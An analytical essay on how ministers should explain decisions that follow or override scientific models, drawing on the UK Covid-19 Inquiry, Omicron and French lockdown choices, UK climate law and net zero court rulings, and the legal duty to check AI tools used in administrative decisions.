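A minister who understands what a model shows still has to decide what to do and explain the decision to people who took no part in it. In spring 2020, UK ministers often explained their decisions by saying they were "following the science". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, they used some form of the phrase at 15 of the 30 press conferences they held between 17 March and 17 April.

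### "Following the science"

The inquiry found that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists had dictated their decisions. The phrase also suggested a single scientific view, when SAGE's advice was a consensus among people who had disagreed, and it changed as evidence came in. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, said the phrase conflated advice and policy, and that some people wanted "to sort of slightly hide behind this at times".

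Boris Johnson told the inquiry that he saw the limits of the phrase after a conversation with Chris Whitty on 28 February 2020, because many of the coming decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could settle. The 15 press conferences all took place after that conversation.

Two witnesses defended the phrase "following the science". Robin Swann, who was Northern Ireland's health minister, denied that it made scientists bear too much responsibility. He said that scientists offered advice, and politicians considered it and then decided. Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, said it was simply true that the government was following the science.

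Swann is right about who held the power, but voters can hold ministers to account only for choices they know the ministers made. Leitch's defence works if "following" the advice means making decisions consistent with it, but several policies can be consistent with the same advice, so this does not explain why a government chose one of them. When ministers relaxed the restrictions in England in the summer of 2020, they gave economic considerations heavy weight. The government published SAGE's papers but not the economic advice. Angela McLean noticed a similar gap at the press conferences, where scientists stood beside ministers and nobody represented the other evidence.

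Nicola Sturgeon did better on 23 April 2020, when she told Scots that the science would never be exact and her government would have to make careful judgments. The inquiry prefers "informed by the science", though it admits that this phrase still leaves out the competing factors. Ministers can repeat the new phrase as easily as the old one, so the inquiry's recommendation to publish economic and social advice alongside the science would help more. The UK Government replied that it would publish SAGE's papers "as and when appropriate" and that the government of the day should judge whether disclosure could do harm. It made no specific commitment on economic advice.

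Ministers may also reject scientific advice. The Covid inquiry's condition is that the reasons for the rejection and its implications must be clearly understood, according to the part of its summary reproduced in the blog post *Covid Inquiry* (Owl, 2025). Ministers in England and France each overrode a model in 2021, with very different results.

### England and Omicron

In December 2021 the Omicron variant was spreading through England faster than any earlier one. According to a Cabinet Office presentation published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Omicron cases were doubling about every two days. Total cases were doubling only about once a month, because the older Delta variant still caused many infections and hid Omicron's growth. England already had "Plan B", which included masks and advice to work from home.

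Officials used a short calculation to show how many hospital admissions Omicron could cause. About 78,000 people caught Omicron on 12 December. With growth of 40% a day, daily infections would reach about 300,000 (78,000 × 1.4⁴) on 16 December. In the Delta wave, 0.78% of infected people had gone into hospital. At that rate, the infections from 16 December alone would lead to about 2,300 admissions. The officials added that if Omicron were half as severe as Delta, admissions would reach the same level only two days later.

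That last point holds while infections are doubling, but it is misleading about the peak. For any given peak in infections, a variant that is half as severe puts half as many people in hospital.

The presentation gave SPI-M-O's estimates for keeping Plan B without further measures. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* gives the actual peaks in England as seven-day averages.

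| Peak | SPI-M-O's estimate with Plan B only | What happened in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions a day | 3,000 to 10,000 | 2,040 |
| Deaths a day | 600 to 6,000 | 253 |
| Patients in hospital | "several times higher" than the 34,000 of January 2021 | 16,696 |

Omicron's severity was one of the main uncertainties. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine assumed that it was intrinsically as severe as Delta, because there was no robust evidence that it was milder. Modellers at Warwick also tried lower values, down to a tenth of Delta's severity. Even at a fifth, their model produced 3,000 to 9,000 hospital admissions a day at the peak without further measures. SPI-M-O (2021), in a statement by its chairs on 19 December, warned that nobody could attach probabilities to the different outcomes, so ministers would have to decide whether to act while the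 outcomes were still uncertain. Waiting might not help, because Christmas would disrupt the data.

Ministers could strengthen the guidance, close nightclubs and indoor hospitality, or also close non-essential shops and limit meetings by law. The proposed measures would last five weeks, with a review after four. The chairs' statement also contained a good argument against acting. In the models, a short, sharp intervention reduced total admissions by only a little over 10%, because most of the admissions it prevented at first came later. It would mainly help hospitals cope by spreading admissions out.

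Some evidence on severity arrived within days. At SAGE's meeting on 23 December, an analysis from South Africa put Omicron's risk of hospital admission at 20% of Delta's, and one from Imperial College put it at 65% to 89%. SPI-M-O pointed out that if Omicron were 20% less severe than Delta, it would cause four times as many hospitalisations as if it were 80% less severe, and would require a very different policy. The minutes, *One hundred and first SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021), record that growth seemed to be slowing, but infections were still doubling every two to three days in most of the country.

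The UK government added no restrictions in England beyond Plan B. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which set their own rules, tightened theirs after Christmas.

Two of the Warwick modellers later examined why the peak had been so hard to predict. As Keeling and Dyson explain in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (2024), early data reveal how fast a variant is growing but not how severe it is. In the simplest epidemic model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

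*S* × (*x* − 1 − ln *x*) / *x*,

where *S* is the share who can still catch the virus, and *x* is one plus the daily growth rate multiplied by the number of days a person stays infectious. With a growth rate of 0.4 and an infectious period of seven days, *x* is 3.8, and the peak is 19% of the population if half can catch the virus but under 10% if a quarter can. Both epidemics start with the same growth rate. Peak admissions also rise in proportion to severity, which was just as uncertain.

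For an Omicron variant half as severe as Delta, Warwick's model had projected a peak of about 13,600 hospital admissions a day with Plan B and about 1,850 with the strictest controls. The actual peak was close to the lower figure, although the government never imposed those controls. Keeling and Dyson attribute the smaller wave partly to differences between Omicron and Delta and partly to people becoming much more cautious in December. The Cabinet Office had seen signs of this caution, such as a 26% fall in London Underground journeys in a week.

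The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* finds "an element of risk" in how all four UK governments handled the last six months of 2021. It concludes that the results would have been "disastrous" if the vaccines had been weaker or if a variant had been as severe as the earlier ones. The UK still recorded over 30,000 deaths of people with Covid-19 in the eight months from November 2021.

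### France and the lockdown Macron refused

President Emmanuel Macron had taken a similar gamble eleven months earlier. In late January 2021 the Alpha variant, first found in England, was spreading in France despite a 6 p.m. curfew. Modellers at two French research institutes, Inserm and the Institut Pasteur, projected that it would soon displace the older virus and push up hospital admissions. The head of Macron's scientific council said publicly that another lockdown would probably be necessary. On 29 January the government instead closed the borders to most travellers from outside the European Union and shut the largest shopping centres.

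Infections stayed roughly level through February and rose steeply in March. Macron extended a regional lockdown to the whole country from 3 April and closed the schools. By late April about 6,000 patients were in intensive care, more than at the peak of the autumn wave. The newspaper Le Monde estimated that the January decision had caused more than 14,000 deaths and put more than 100,000 additional people in hospital. Any such estimate covers only harm to health, and depends on how far a February lockdown would have cut infections and what France would have done when it ended.

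In late March, Macron defended himself by saying he had been right in January because the explosion that all the models predicted had not happened. A few days later, when he announced the national lockdown, his defence was that France had gained precious days of freedom and weeks of schooling.

The first defence is weak, because a new variant can grow quickly for weeks before total infections rise. Suppose one causes 3,000 of 20,000 daily infections and grows by 40% a week, while the older virus declines by 15% a week. Daily infections would be 20,400 after four weeks, almost the same as at the start, and 48,900 after eight. A flat February was therefore compatible with the modellers' warning, although some of their projections had put the rise too early.

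Macron's second defence is better. He accepts that waiting did harm but claims that it was still worth it. Scientists have no special authority to reject that claim, and voters can judge it for themselves.

### Judging the decision by what was known

The English decision turned out better than the French one, but that doesn't show it was a better decision, because poor decisions often turn out well. Suppose a minister believes that a new variant has a four in five chance of being mild, in which case 2,000 people will die without restrictions, and a one in five chance of being severe, in which case 50,000 will. Waiting leads to 11,600 deaths on average. If restrictions would reduce the average to 6,000, the minister has to decide whether avoiding restrictions is worth an average of 5,600 more deaths. Even if it isn't, there is a four in five chance that the variant will be mild and waiting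 will look wise.

On the evidence available at the time, the case for waiting in England was weak on 17 December, because there was no good evidence that Omicron was milder and the modellers had warned that late measures might fail. The case was considerably stronger by 23 December, when ministers could point to the South African data, the rapid booster campaign and the fall in travel. Their decision was defensible by then, but also lucky, since Imperial's analysis of British data suggested a much more severe virus than the South African data did. Macron's decision was also defensible as a choice to accept more illness in return for open schools, but less so as a forecast that the modellers were wrong.

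A minister who overrides a model should say whether they think an assumption is wrong or accept the estimates but weigh the harms differently. Advisers should check any claim that an assumption is wrong and publish their answer. A minister who weighs the harms differently should take responsibility for that judgement.

Some overrides involve neither kind of reason. In October 2020, advisers told Northern Ireland's ministers that six weeks of restrictions were necessary. The ministers were divided along party lines and chose four. They then extended the restrictions for a week, let them lapse for a week and brought them back for two more. Cases rose by 25% around the time of the lapse. Nobody had shown that four weeks would achieve two-thirds of the benefit of six, though a compromise between six weeks and none may be easy to agree on.

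### A law that requires reasons

UK climate law has a formal procedure for such disagreements. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that recommends the level of each carbon budget. If the government sets a different level, it must publish its reasons. The Act also lists matters the government must consider, including technology, the economy, public spending and fuel poverty.

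In February 2025 the committee recommended that the seventh budget limit emissions to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, for the five years from 2038 to 2042. That is an average of 107 million tonnes a year, about 87% below the 1990 level. The government agreed, and laid a draft order for the same amount before parliament on 2 June 2026, as Hansard's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026) records.

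Both Houses must approve a carbon budget and can reject it. The sixth budget went to a small committee and never had a full debate in the Commons, according to *Analysis*, a briefing by the climate think tank ECIU. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) reports that the government accepted the Environmental Audit Committee's request not to repeat this for the seventh budget. That budget became law on 24 June, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). The government promised to publish a plan for meeting it as soon as reasonably practical after Parliament's approval, according to the UK government's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*.

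The requirement makes it politically risky to ignore the committee without an argument, but a government that accepts the recommended figure need not explain why. It can present the figure as the experts' decision, much as ministers did in spring 2020. Yet the figure reflects judgments about costs and how quickly people will change their cars and boilers, as well as climate science. The committee's chair, Nigel Topping, seemed aware of the problem. In the Climate Change Committee's *Response to the Government’s Seventh Carbon Budget target* (2026), he welcomed the decision but said that the government "must make its own pathway".

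A short statement of reasons for agreeing with the committee would be worthwhile if it had to name the main costs, who will bear them and which minister accepts them, even if officials copied the reasons themselves from the committee's report. The courts have had to consider how much detail the government's plans for earlier budgets needed. Parliament can remove the whole procedure, and the Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal the Act.

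### Choosing advisers who agree

The Act makes it harder for ministers to avoid giving reasons by finding more agreeable advisers, because the committee is permanent and its advice is public. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had more freedom to choose his advisers. In 2025 he picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group, shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The group's July report argued that greenhouse gases were probably affecting the US climate less severely than many scientists believe. S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) describes how the administration used the report to justify its proposal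 to repeal the finding that these gases endanger health.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that advise the US government to hold open meetings, keep open records and have a fair balance of views. Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under the Act in August 2025. The Energy Department replied that the Act did not apply, because the scientists had only exchanged facts or information with an official, and that the case no longer mattered, because the scientists' group had disbanded.

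Judge William Young rejected the first argument in September. He found that the group had given substantive policy advice, but he refused an immediate injunction because he saw no irreparable injury, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that the government's lawyer said at a later hearing that the government was no longer contesting the merits of the claim against the department. Young then ordered the department to release records, which indicated that the group had met in secret at least 18 times, according to TribLive's *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*.

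On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law. The Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and its fellow plaintiff had asked him to set aside the department's unlawful actions. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he instead declared that releasing the records had remedied the harm of being denied information. He also dismissed EPA from the case, for lack of persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. EPA reversed the endangerment finding the next month.

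Wright wrote in the report's foreword that he had not controlled the group's conclusions. That may well be true, but a minister has little need to control the conclusions of five people if he knows their views before he appoints them. A minister can reasonably ask critics to examine the mainstream view, and SAGE might have benefited from more of that. But the critics should work in the open, alongside people who can answer them. The American law required this, but the ruling came six months after the report was published, and the administration had already used the report by then.

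Secrecy can also weaken fairly chosen government advisers. David King, a former UK chief scientific adviser, set up a rival panel called Independent SAGE in spring 2020. One of its members, Susan Michie, told the Covid-19 inquiry that the main reason for creating it was the early secrecy about SAGE's membership, minutes and reports.

### A statement of reasons

The following statement is a reply to the commission for an imaginary epidemic in England, and its figures are illustrative. The health secretary asked modellers to compare five options and set a limit of a 1 in 20 chance of needing more than 20,000 hospital beds. The minister has decided against the option that met this limit at the lowest cost.

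- Decision. From 19 October the government will give stronger advice to work from home and meet fewer people (option b). It will not close pubs and restaurants (option c).
- What the models showed. With data to 6 October, the combined estimate is a 12% chance of needing more than 20,000 beds before 31 March under option (b), and 4% under option (c). One of the four models puts the chance under (b) at 25%. I accept these estimates.
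- What else I weighed. The Treasury estimates that option (c) would cost 30,000 jobs, mostly held by people under 30 on low pay. Nobody could estimate the effect on loneliness, and I have not treated it as zero.
- Why I chose option (b). I set a limit of 5% and am now accepting 12%. I think that the added risk is worth taking to protect those jobs. This is my judgment and not a scientific finding.
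- Who advised and who decided. The chief medical officer recommended option (c). I decided on option (b) on 12 October.
- What would reverse the decision. I will bring in option (c) within two days if patients with the virus occupy 9,000 beds, or if that number doubles in less than 14 days. The regulations are ready. I will review the decision on 2 November in any case.
- Publication. The commission, the results of each model and the Treasury's analysis accompany this statement.
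- Signed by the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care, with name and date.

The figure of 9,000 beds comes from a calculation that officials should do for any such promise. If new rules take two days to start and another 14 to slow the demand for beds, demand keeps growing for 16 days after the trigger is reached. If demand doubles every 14 days, the trigger can be at most 20,000 / 2^(16/14), or about 9,000. If it doubles every seven days, the trigger can be at most about 4,100, which is why the statement includes a second trigger for faster growth.

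No trigger based on hospital data would have worked against Omicron. Infections were doubling every two days and took seven to ten days to lead to admissions, so admissions could multiply by 11 to 32 before a new rule could affect them. To keep admissions under 3,000 a day, ministers would have had to act at about 90 to 270 a day. Hospitals in England were already admitting 643 patients a day at the lowest point in late November, mostly because of Delta. In an epidemic that fast, a minister has to base the trigger on infections or admit that a decision to wait may be impossible to reverse in time.

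## Holding the decision-maker to account afterwards

A signed statement of reasons helps only if somebody outside the government can later compare it with what the minister knew. In the UK the government can publish the advice, a court can review the decision, or a public inquiry can investigate it. Each of these needs different records:

- Publication needs the advice itself, its date and the minister's reasons.
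- A court needs the papers the minister read before deciding, because the judge asks what that person knew, not what the department knew.
- An inquiry needs almost everything else too, including emails, private notes, rejected options, and the code and data for any model it wants someone to rerun.

### Publishing the advice

When England went into lockdown on 23 March 2020, the public could read a few of SAGE's papers but none of its minutes. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government released the first batch of papers on 20 March and the second on 30 March. On 4 May it named the participants who had agreed to be named. It published the minutes of all SAGE's meetings on 29 May, 67 days after the lockdown began, and from then on usually published minutes and papers within two weeks of a meeting.

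The government's established practice was to keep SAGE's minutes secret until a crisis was over. It also had security concerns and wanted ministers to be able to consider their options in confidence. The Cabinet Office, not SAGE, decided to withhold the minutes, and most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication. Patrick Vallance, who started the process that led to publication, told the inquiry that the minutes and papers should have been public from the beginning.

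One argument for openness is that outsiders can correct mistakes. If SAGE had published its estimate of the doubling time and the evidence for it early in March 2020, more groups could have challenged the estimate before the lockdown. Another is that people the government orders to stay at home are entitled to know why. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, warned that secrecy leads to speculation and then to distrust.

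Chris Whitty agreed that publication should be the default but had doubts about naming the scientists. Many SAGE participants suffered abuse after the government identified them. He told the inquiry that if scientists or their families become targets, the best experts may refuse to advise, and the public would lose more than it gained from openness.

This is a good reason to let some advisers remain anonymous, but not to withhold what they said. Anonymity also prevents the public from checking advisers' interests or noticing that a discipline is missing. A government could publish the minutes at once, name the chairs, and list the other participants' disciplines and financial interests without their names.

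Ministers' need to consider options in private is a better argument for secrecy, but it mostly stops applying once they have decided. The Otago Daily Times' *Politics and pandemic planning* reports that New Zealand's cabinet has agreed that in a future pandemic the government will publish, within five working days, the advice behind any major decision affecting individual rights. The difference between this promise and SAGE's later practice could matter a great deal when infections grow as fast as they did in March 2020.

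The other UK governments differed in how much advice they published. Wales published nearly all its technical advice from May 2020. Scotland published short summaries of its advisory group's meetings from the start, but no full minutes until November, and it released the group's advisory papers only twice. Northern Ireland did not publish its group's minutes. The UK government in London did not publish its economic advice, so outsiders could examine the estimates of illness but not the economic estimates that ministers had weighed against them.

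### What a minister has to find out

Publication lets people criticise a decision, but a court can make the government take it again. The leading English case on what a minister must find out before deciding reached the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in 1976. Tameside council, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It therefore had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

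The education secretary lost. As Samiul Huq explains, Lord Diplock asked whether the secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure would be satisfactory. The secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage reasonably well without those teachers.

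Judges have since applied this duty leniently. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what to look into and how far. A claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not just that further inquiries would have been sensible. The Court of Appeal reaffirmed in 2019 that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wide discretion, as most ministers do when choosing a policy.

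Courts can catch a serious omission even under this lenient standard. In 2022 the High Court ruled against the government over its guidance from March and April 2020 on discharging hospital patients to care homes. The court found no evidence that the health secretary had considered the risk that patients without symptoms would infect residents.

### The net zero plans in court

The clearest rulings on what a model-based briefing must contain concern the UK's plans for cutting emissions. The Climate Change Act requires a minister to prepare policies that the minister considers will meet the country's carbon budgets, and to report them to parliament. The campaign groups Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged two successive plans and won both times.

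The first plan was the Net Zero Strategy of October 2021, which the energy minister, Greg Hands, approved. It gave emissions paths for the whole economy and for each sector. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. They expected other policies to deliver the rest.

In July 2022 Mr Justice Holgate ruled that the papers given to Hands left out information that the law required him to have. They did not include how much each policy would contribute, so he could not judge for himself which policies mattered most or whether the remaining 5% was realistic. Civil servants had much of this information, but English courts do not assume that ministers know everything their officials know. The report to parliament was also unlawful, because it omitted the 95% figure and the contributions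 of individual policies.

The judge rejected the campaigners' argument that the quantified policies had to add up to 100%. He held that a minister may rely partly on judgment but must know how large a gap that judgment has to fill. He ordered the government to give parliament a new report by the end of March 2023, and the strategy stayed in force in the meantime.

The new plan, which Grant Shapps approved as energy secretary, listed the emissions cuts expected from each quantified policy. Together they came to 97% of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget. But Shapps's papers contained too little information about the risk that individual policies would fail or fall short, although Holgate had already said that a minister must obviously consider this risk.

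In May 2024 Mr Justice Sheldon found that Shapps had assumed every policy would be delivered in full. The evidence did not support that assumption, so Shapps's conclusion that the plan would meet the budgets was irrational. The campaigners won on four of their five grounds, and the government had to produce another plan within 12 months. After an extension, it published one in October 2025.

A minister needs to know each policy's expected contribution and its risks. Suppose a plan would deliver 97% of the required cuts if everything worked. If one policy that accounts for 20 percentage points achieves only half its savings, the total falls to 87%. If every policy falls short by a tenth, the total is also about 87%. The minister should rescue or replace the one policy in the first case and add a safety margin throughout in the second, but cannot tell from the total alone which is necessary.

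Neither judge told the government which policies to choose or how much risk to accept. Courts can hold an office to account for a decision more easily than the person who made it. By the time of the 2024 judgment, Shapps had become defence secretary, so a successor had to repair the plan.

### Asking whether the AI is reliable

Samiul Huq argues that the Tameside duty also applies when an official relies on AI. If a system materially influences a decision, the authority should investigate whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How thoroughly it must investigate would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

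The comparison with Tameside is convincing because the education secretary knew that teachers might refuse to help but not what would follow if they did, and an official may likewise know that a fraud-detection system makes mistakes but not how often. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its warnings are right. An official told only that the system "catches 90% of fraud" cannot sensibly decide how much weight to give a warning.

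Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the existing standard is demanding enough. He argues that the duty should be stricter when AI contributes significantly to a decision, or at least that courts should review such decisions more closely when they put fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks courts can be this demanding under the existing test, because when an official relies substantially on a system, the system's reliability may be so central that it is irrational to decide without knowing how reliable it is.

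The disagreement matters most when an agency has made some inquiries but not enough. Suppose it read the supplier's brochure, which claimed high accuracy, but never tested the system on its own cases. Under the existing standard, it could argue that a reasonable authority might have been satisfied with the brochure. A stricter court could ask whether the agency should have been satisfied. Stricter review would require judges to assess how well agencies test software, which judges are not trained to do.

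Craig's approach is better for decisions such as refusing benefits or asylum, where one mistake can do great harm and the agency can run a test much more easily than the claimant. Huq's approach is probably enough for less serious decisions, and courts could adopt it without changing their threshold for intervening. Neither approach helps a claimant who never learns that the agency used AI.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

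An inquiry can ask what a court usually avoids, which is how much harm a decision did. The Covid-19 inquiry's executive summary stated that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure rests on evidence from Neil Ferguson and on work by his Imperial College colleagues. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, made the underlying estimate as follows:

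1. They built a model of how the virus spread by age group, in care homes and in the wider community, for each of England's seven health service regions.
2. They adjusted the model until it matched the records of deaths, hospital patients, tests and antibodies in blood donors. The rate of transmission could change direction only at selected dates, mostly when government policy changed.
3. The adjusted model put deaths up to 1 July at 48,600.
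4. They moved the first lockdown a week earlier and ran the model again. Deaths fell to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400.

The central estimates differ by 23,000 deaths. Subtracting each end of the range from 48,600 gives about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths avoided. Delaying lockdown by another week would have raised the total to 132,800. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also brought forward its autumn measures. The estimate stops in July, so it does not show how many of those 23,000 people would have survived the winter.

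*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a simpler model and found a larger benefit. It found that acting a week earlier would have meant about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and could have cut full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

In February 2026, Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to the inquiry's wording. He wrote in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the estimate assumed earlier dates for both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March. In the scenario, the voluntary measures therefore began on about 9 March, a week before the date in the inquiry's summary.

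That correction affects who should answer for the deaths. On 5 March SAGE had not advised asking the whole population to avoid contact, so a prime minister who failed to do so on 9 March was not ignoring its advice. Some of the responsibility for those 23,000 deaths would therefore belong to the advisers.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the main report said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths, and that it based its conclusion about timing on all the evidence, not on one model. He added that the published paper had not made clear the role of the voluntary measures. The inquiry has since introduced stronger checks on the statistics in its summaries.

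Other critics dispute the model itself. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. More specifically, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that the Imperial model did not let transmission change freely enough around the lockdown. They rebuilt it with fewer constraints and changed several other inputs to match the published studies that Imperial had cited. The rebuilt model estimated that infections were already falling before 23 March.

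They reached the same conclusion by working backwards from daily deaths, using the usual time between infection and death. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun also pointed to an early peak. This is substantial evidence, though people may misremember dates or attribute another illness to the virus. But Imperial's team found that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. Nobody can settle the matter directly, because England's first random survey of infections did not begin until late April.

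The disagreement is about a single week, but it makes a large difference to the estimated benefit of locking down earlier. Suppose infections fall by 5% a day under a lockdown. If they were growing by 10% a day from 16 to 23 March, a mandatory lockdown on 16 March would have prevented 59% of the infections after that date, compared with 26% if they were level that week.

If Wood and colleagues are right, the voluntary measures did much to curb infections, and the mandatory lockdown was less important than the UK Covid-19 Inquiry believed. Even then, acting earlier would have saved many lives, because the voluntary measures would have begun while infections were growing fast. The inquiry partly accepts this, saying in its short summary that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

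The inquiry criticised ministers for hiding behind science and for confusing scenarios with forecasts, but then presented a scenario as an established fact itself. It could hardly have avoided models, but it could have followed the rules it recommends to advisers by printing the range, naming the main assumptions and citing a second model. The number also measures harm rather than fault, so to decide whether Boris Johnson acted reasonably, the inquiry had to examine what he knew in March 2020, which a model fitted to later data cannot show.

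### What the government did with the findings

The inquiry's report on political decisions made 19 recommendations, two of which were not for the UK government to answer. In its March 2026 response, the government said it "broadly agrees" with them and listed actions on each, but some of the actions are much firmer than others.

- Already done. The chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will receive invitations to observe SAGE from the start of an emergency. The government's crisis manual now recommends separate cabinet committees for strategy and operations.
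- Drafted or promised. Officials have drafted plans for a central taskforce and tested parts of them in an exercise. The government will review the terms and support it offers to scientific advisers by 2027, and the main law on civil emergencies by March 2027. The prime minister will arrange cover in case he or she cannot work.
- Declined. The government will not require by law an assessment of how decisions affect children's rights, because it fears that officials would write them mechanically. It also doubts that a single website for all emergency rules is the best approach.

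Some of the completed work was not a response to this report. The government updated the crisis manual in April 2025, seven months before the report came out, although it says it had already made changes in response to the inquiry's earlier report on preparedness.

A duty to give reasons can be effective when a court enforces it, as the net zero cases show. The objection that compulsory children's rights assessments can become a formality is reasonable, but it applies to nearly every duty to give reasons, including those in climate law.

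Outsiders can follow the government's progress on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard. The UK Government's guide to it, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025), describes two labels, "open" for work under way and "closed" for recommendations fully carried out. Neither label fits a recommendation that the government has declined. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) records an early closure, the preparedness report's recommendation to simplify the structures for emergency planning. The government redesigned the dashboard in November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025).

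A government that tracks its own progress on inquiry recommendations has an incentive to mark them as closed too early. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK therefore runs a separate *Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*, with four ratings from "on track" to "rejected". According to the tracker, governments have fully carried out very few recommendations from past healthcare inquiries, partly because ministers faced too little pressure. Smaller proposals, such as the training module for ministers, can be missing from both the government's list and the families' tracker.

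### Speed, consequences and reach

| | Speed | Consequences | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 67 days after the first lockdown for SAGE's minutes, later about two weeks | None unless parliament, the press or voters act | Only what the government releases |
| Courts | 9 and 13 months after the two net zero plans | An order to decide again or publish more | Whether the decision was lawful, if somebody can afford to challenge it |
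| Inquiry | Five years and eight months after the first lockdown | Recommendations that the government may decline | Almost everything, including private notes |

Courts are well suited to reviewing carbon plans because a judgment that arrives a year after the plan still comes a decade before the emissions the plan governs, and the statute gives judges a definite target to check the minister's papers against. In an epidemic, a judgment that arrives a year later is useful mainly for the next emergency. Of the three ways to hold the decision-maker to account, only prompt publication could change a lockdown decision while it still matters.

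The inquiry reached furthest, but it reported more than three years after Johnson had left office, and it cannot by law rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Anna-Louise Marsh-Rees, who took part in it and whose father died in Wales after catching the virus in hospital, argues in *Public inquiries* that gathering evidence and reaching conclusions are not the same as delivering accountability. She is right by Bovens's definition, because Johnson had to explain himself to the inquiry but it could impose no penalty beyond criticism.

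If ministers had to return to parliament, it could act faster than a court and with more effect than an inquiry. England's first lockdown rules took effect in March 2020, but the House of Commons did not vote on them until May. The inquiry recommended that parliament should normally approve such rules before they take effect. It said that when there is no time for this, the rules should typically expire within two months, and ministers should report every two months on how they have used their powers. The UK Government agreed that expiry dates and duties to report can be useful, but left the choice of procedure to whichever government faces the emergency.

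An expiry date on the rules would require the minister who made the decision to defend it while still in office. If the government also had to publish the advice and the statement of reasons a week before the vote on renewal, members of parliament could ask which assumptions had turned out wrong and refuse to renew the rules if the minister did not know.
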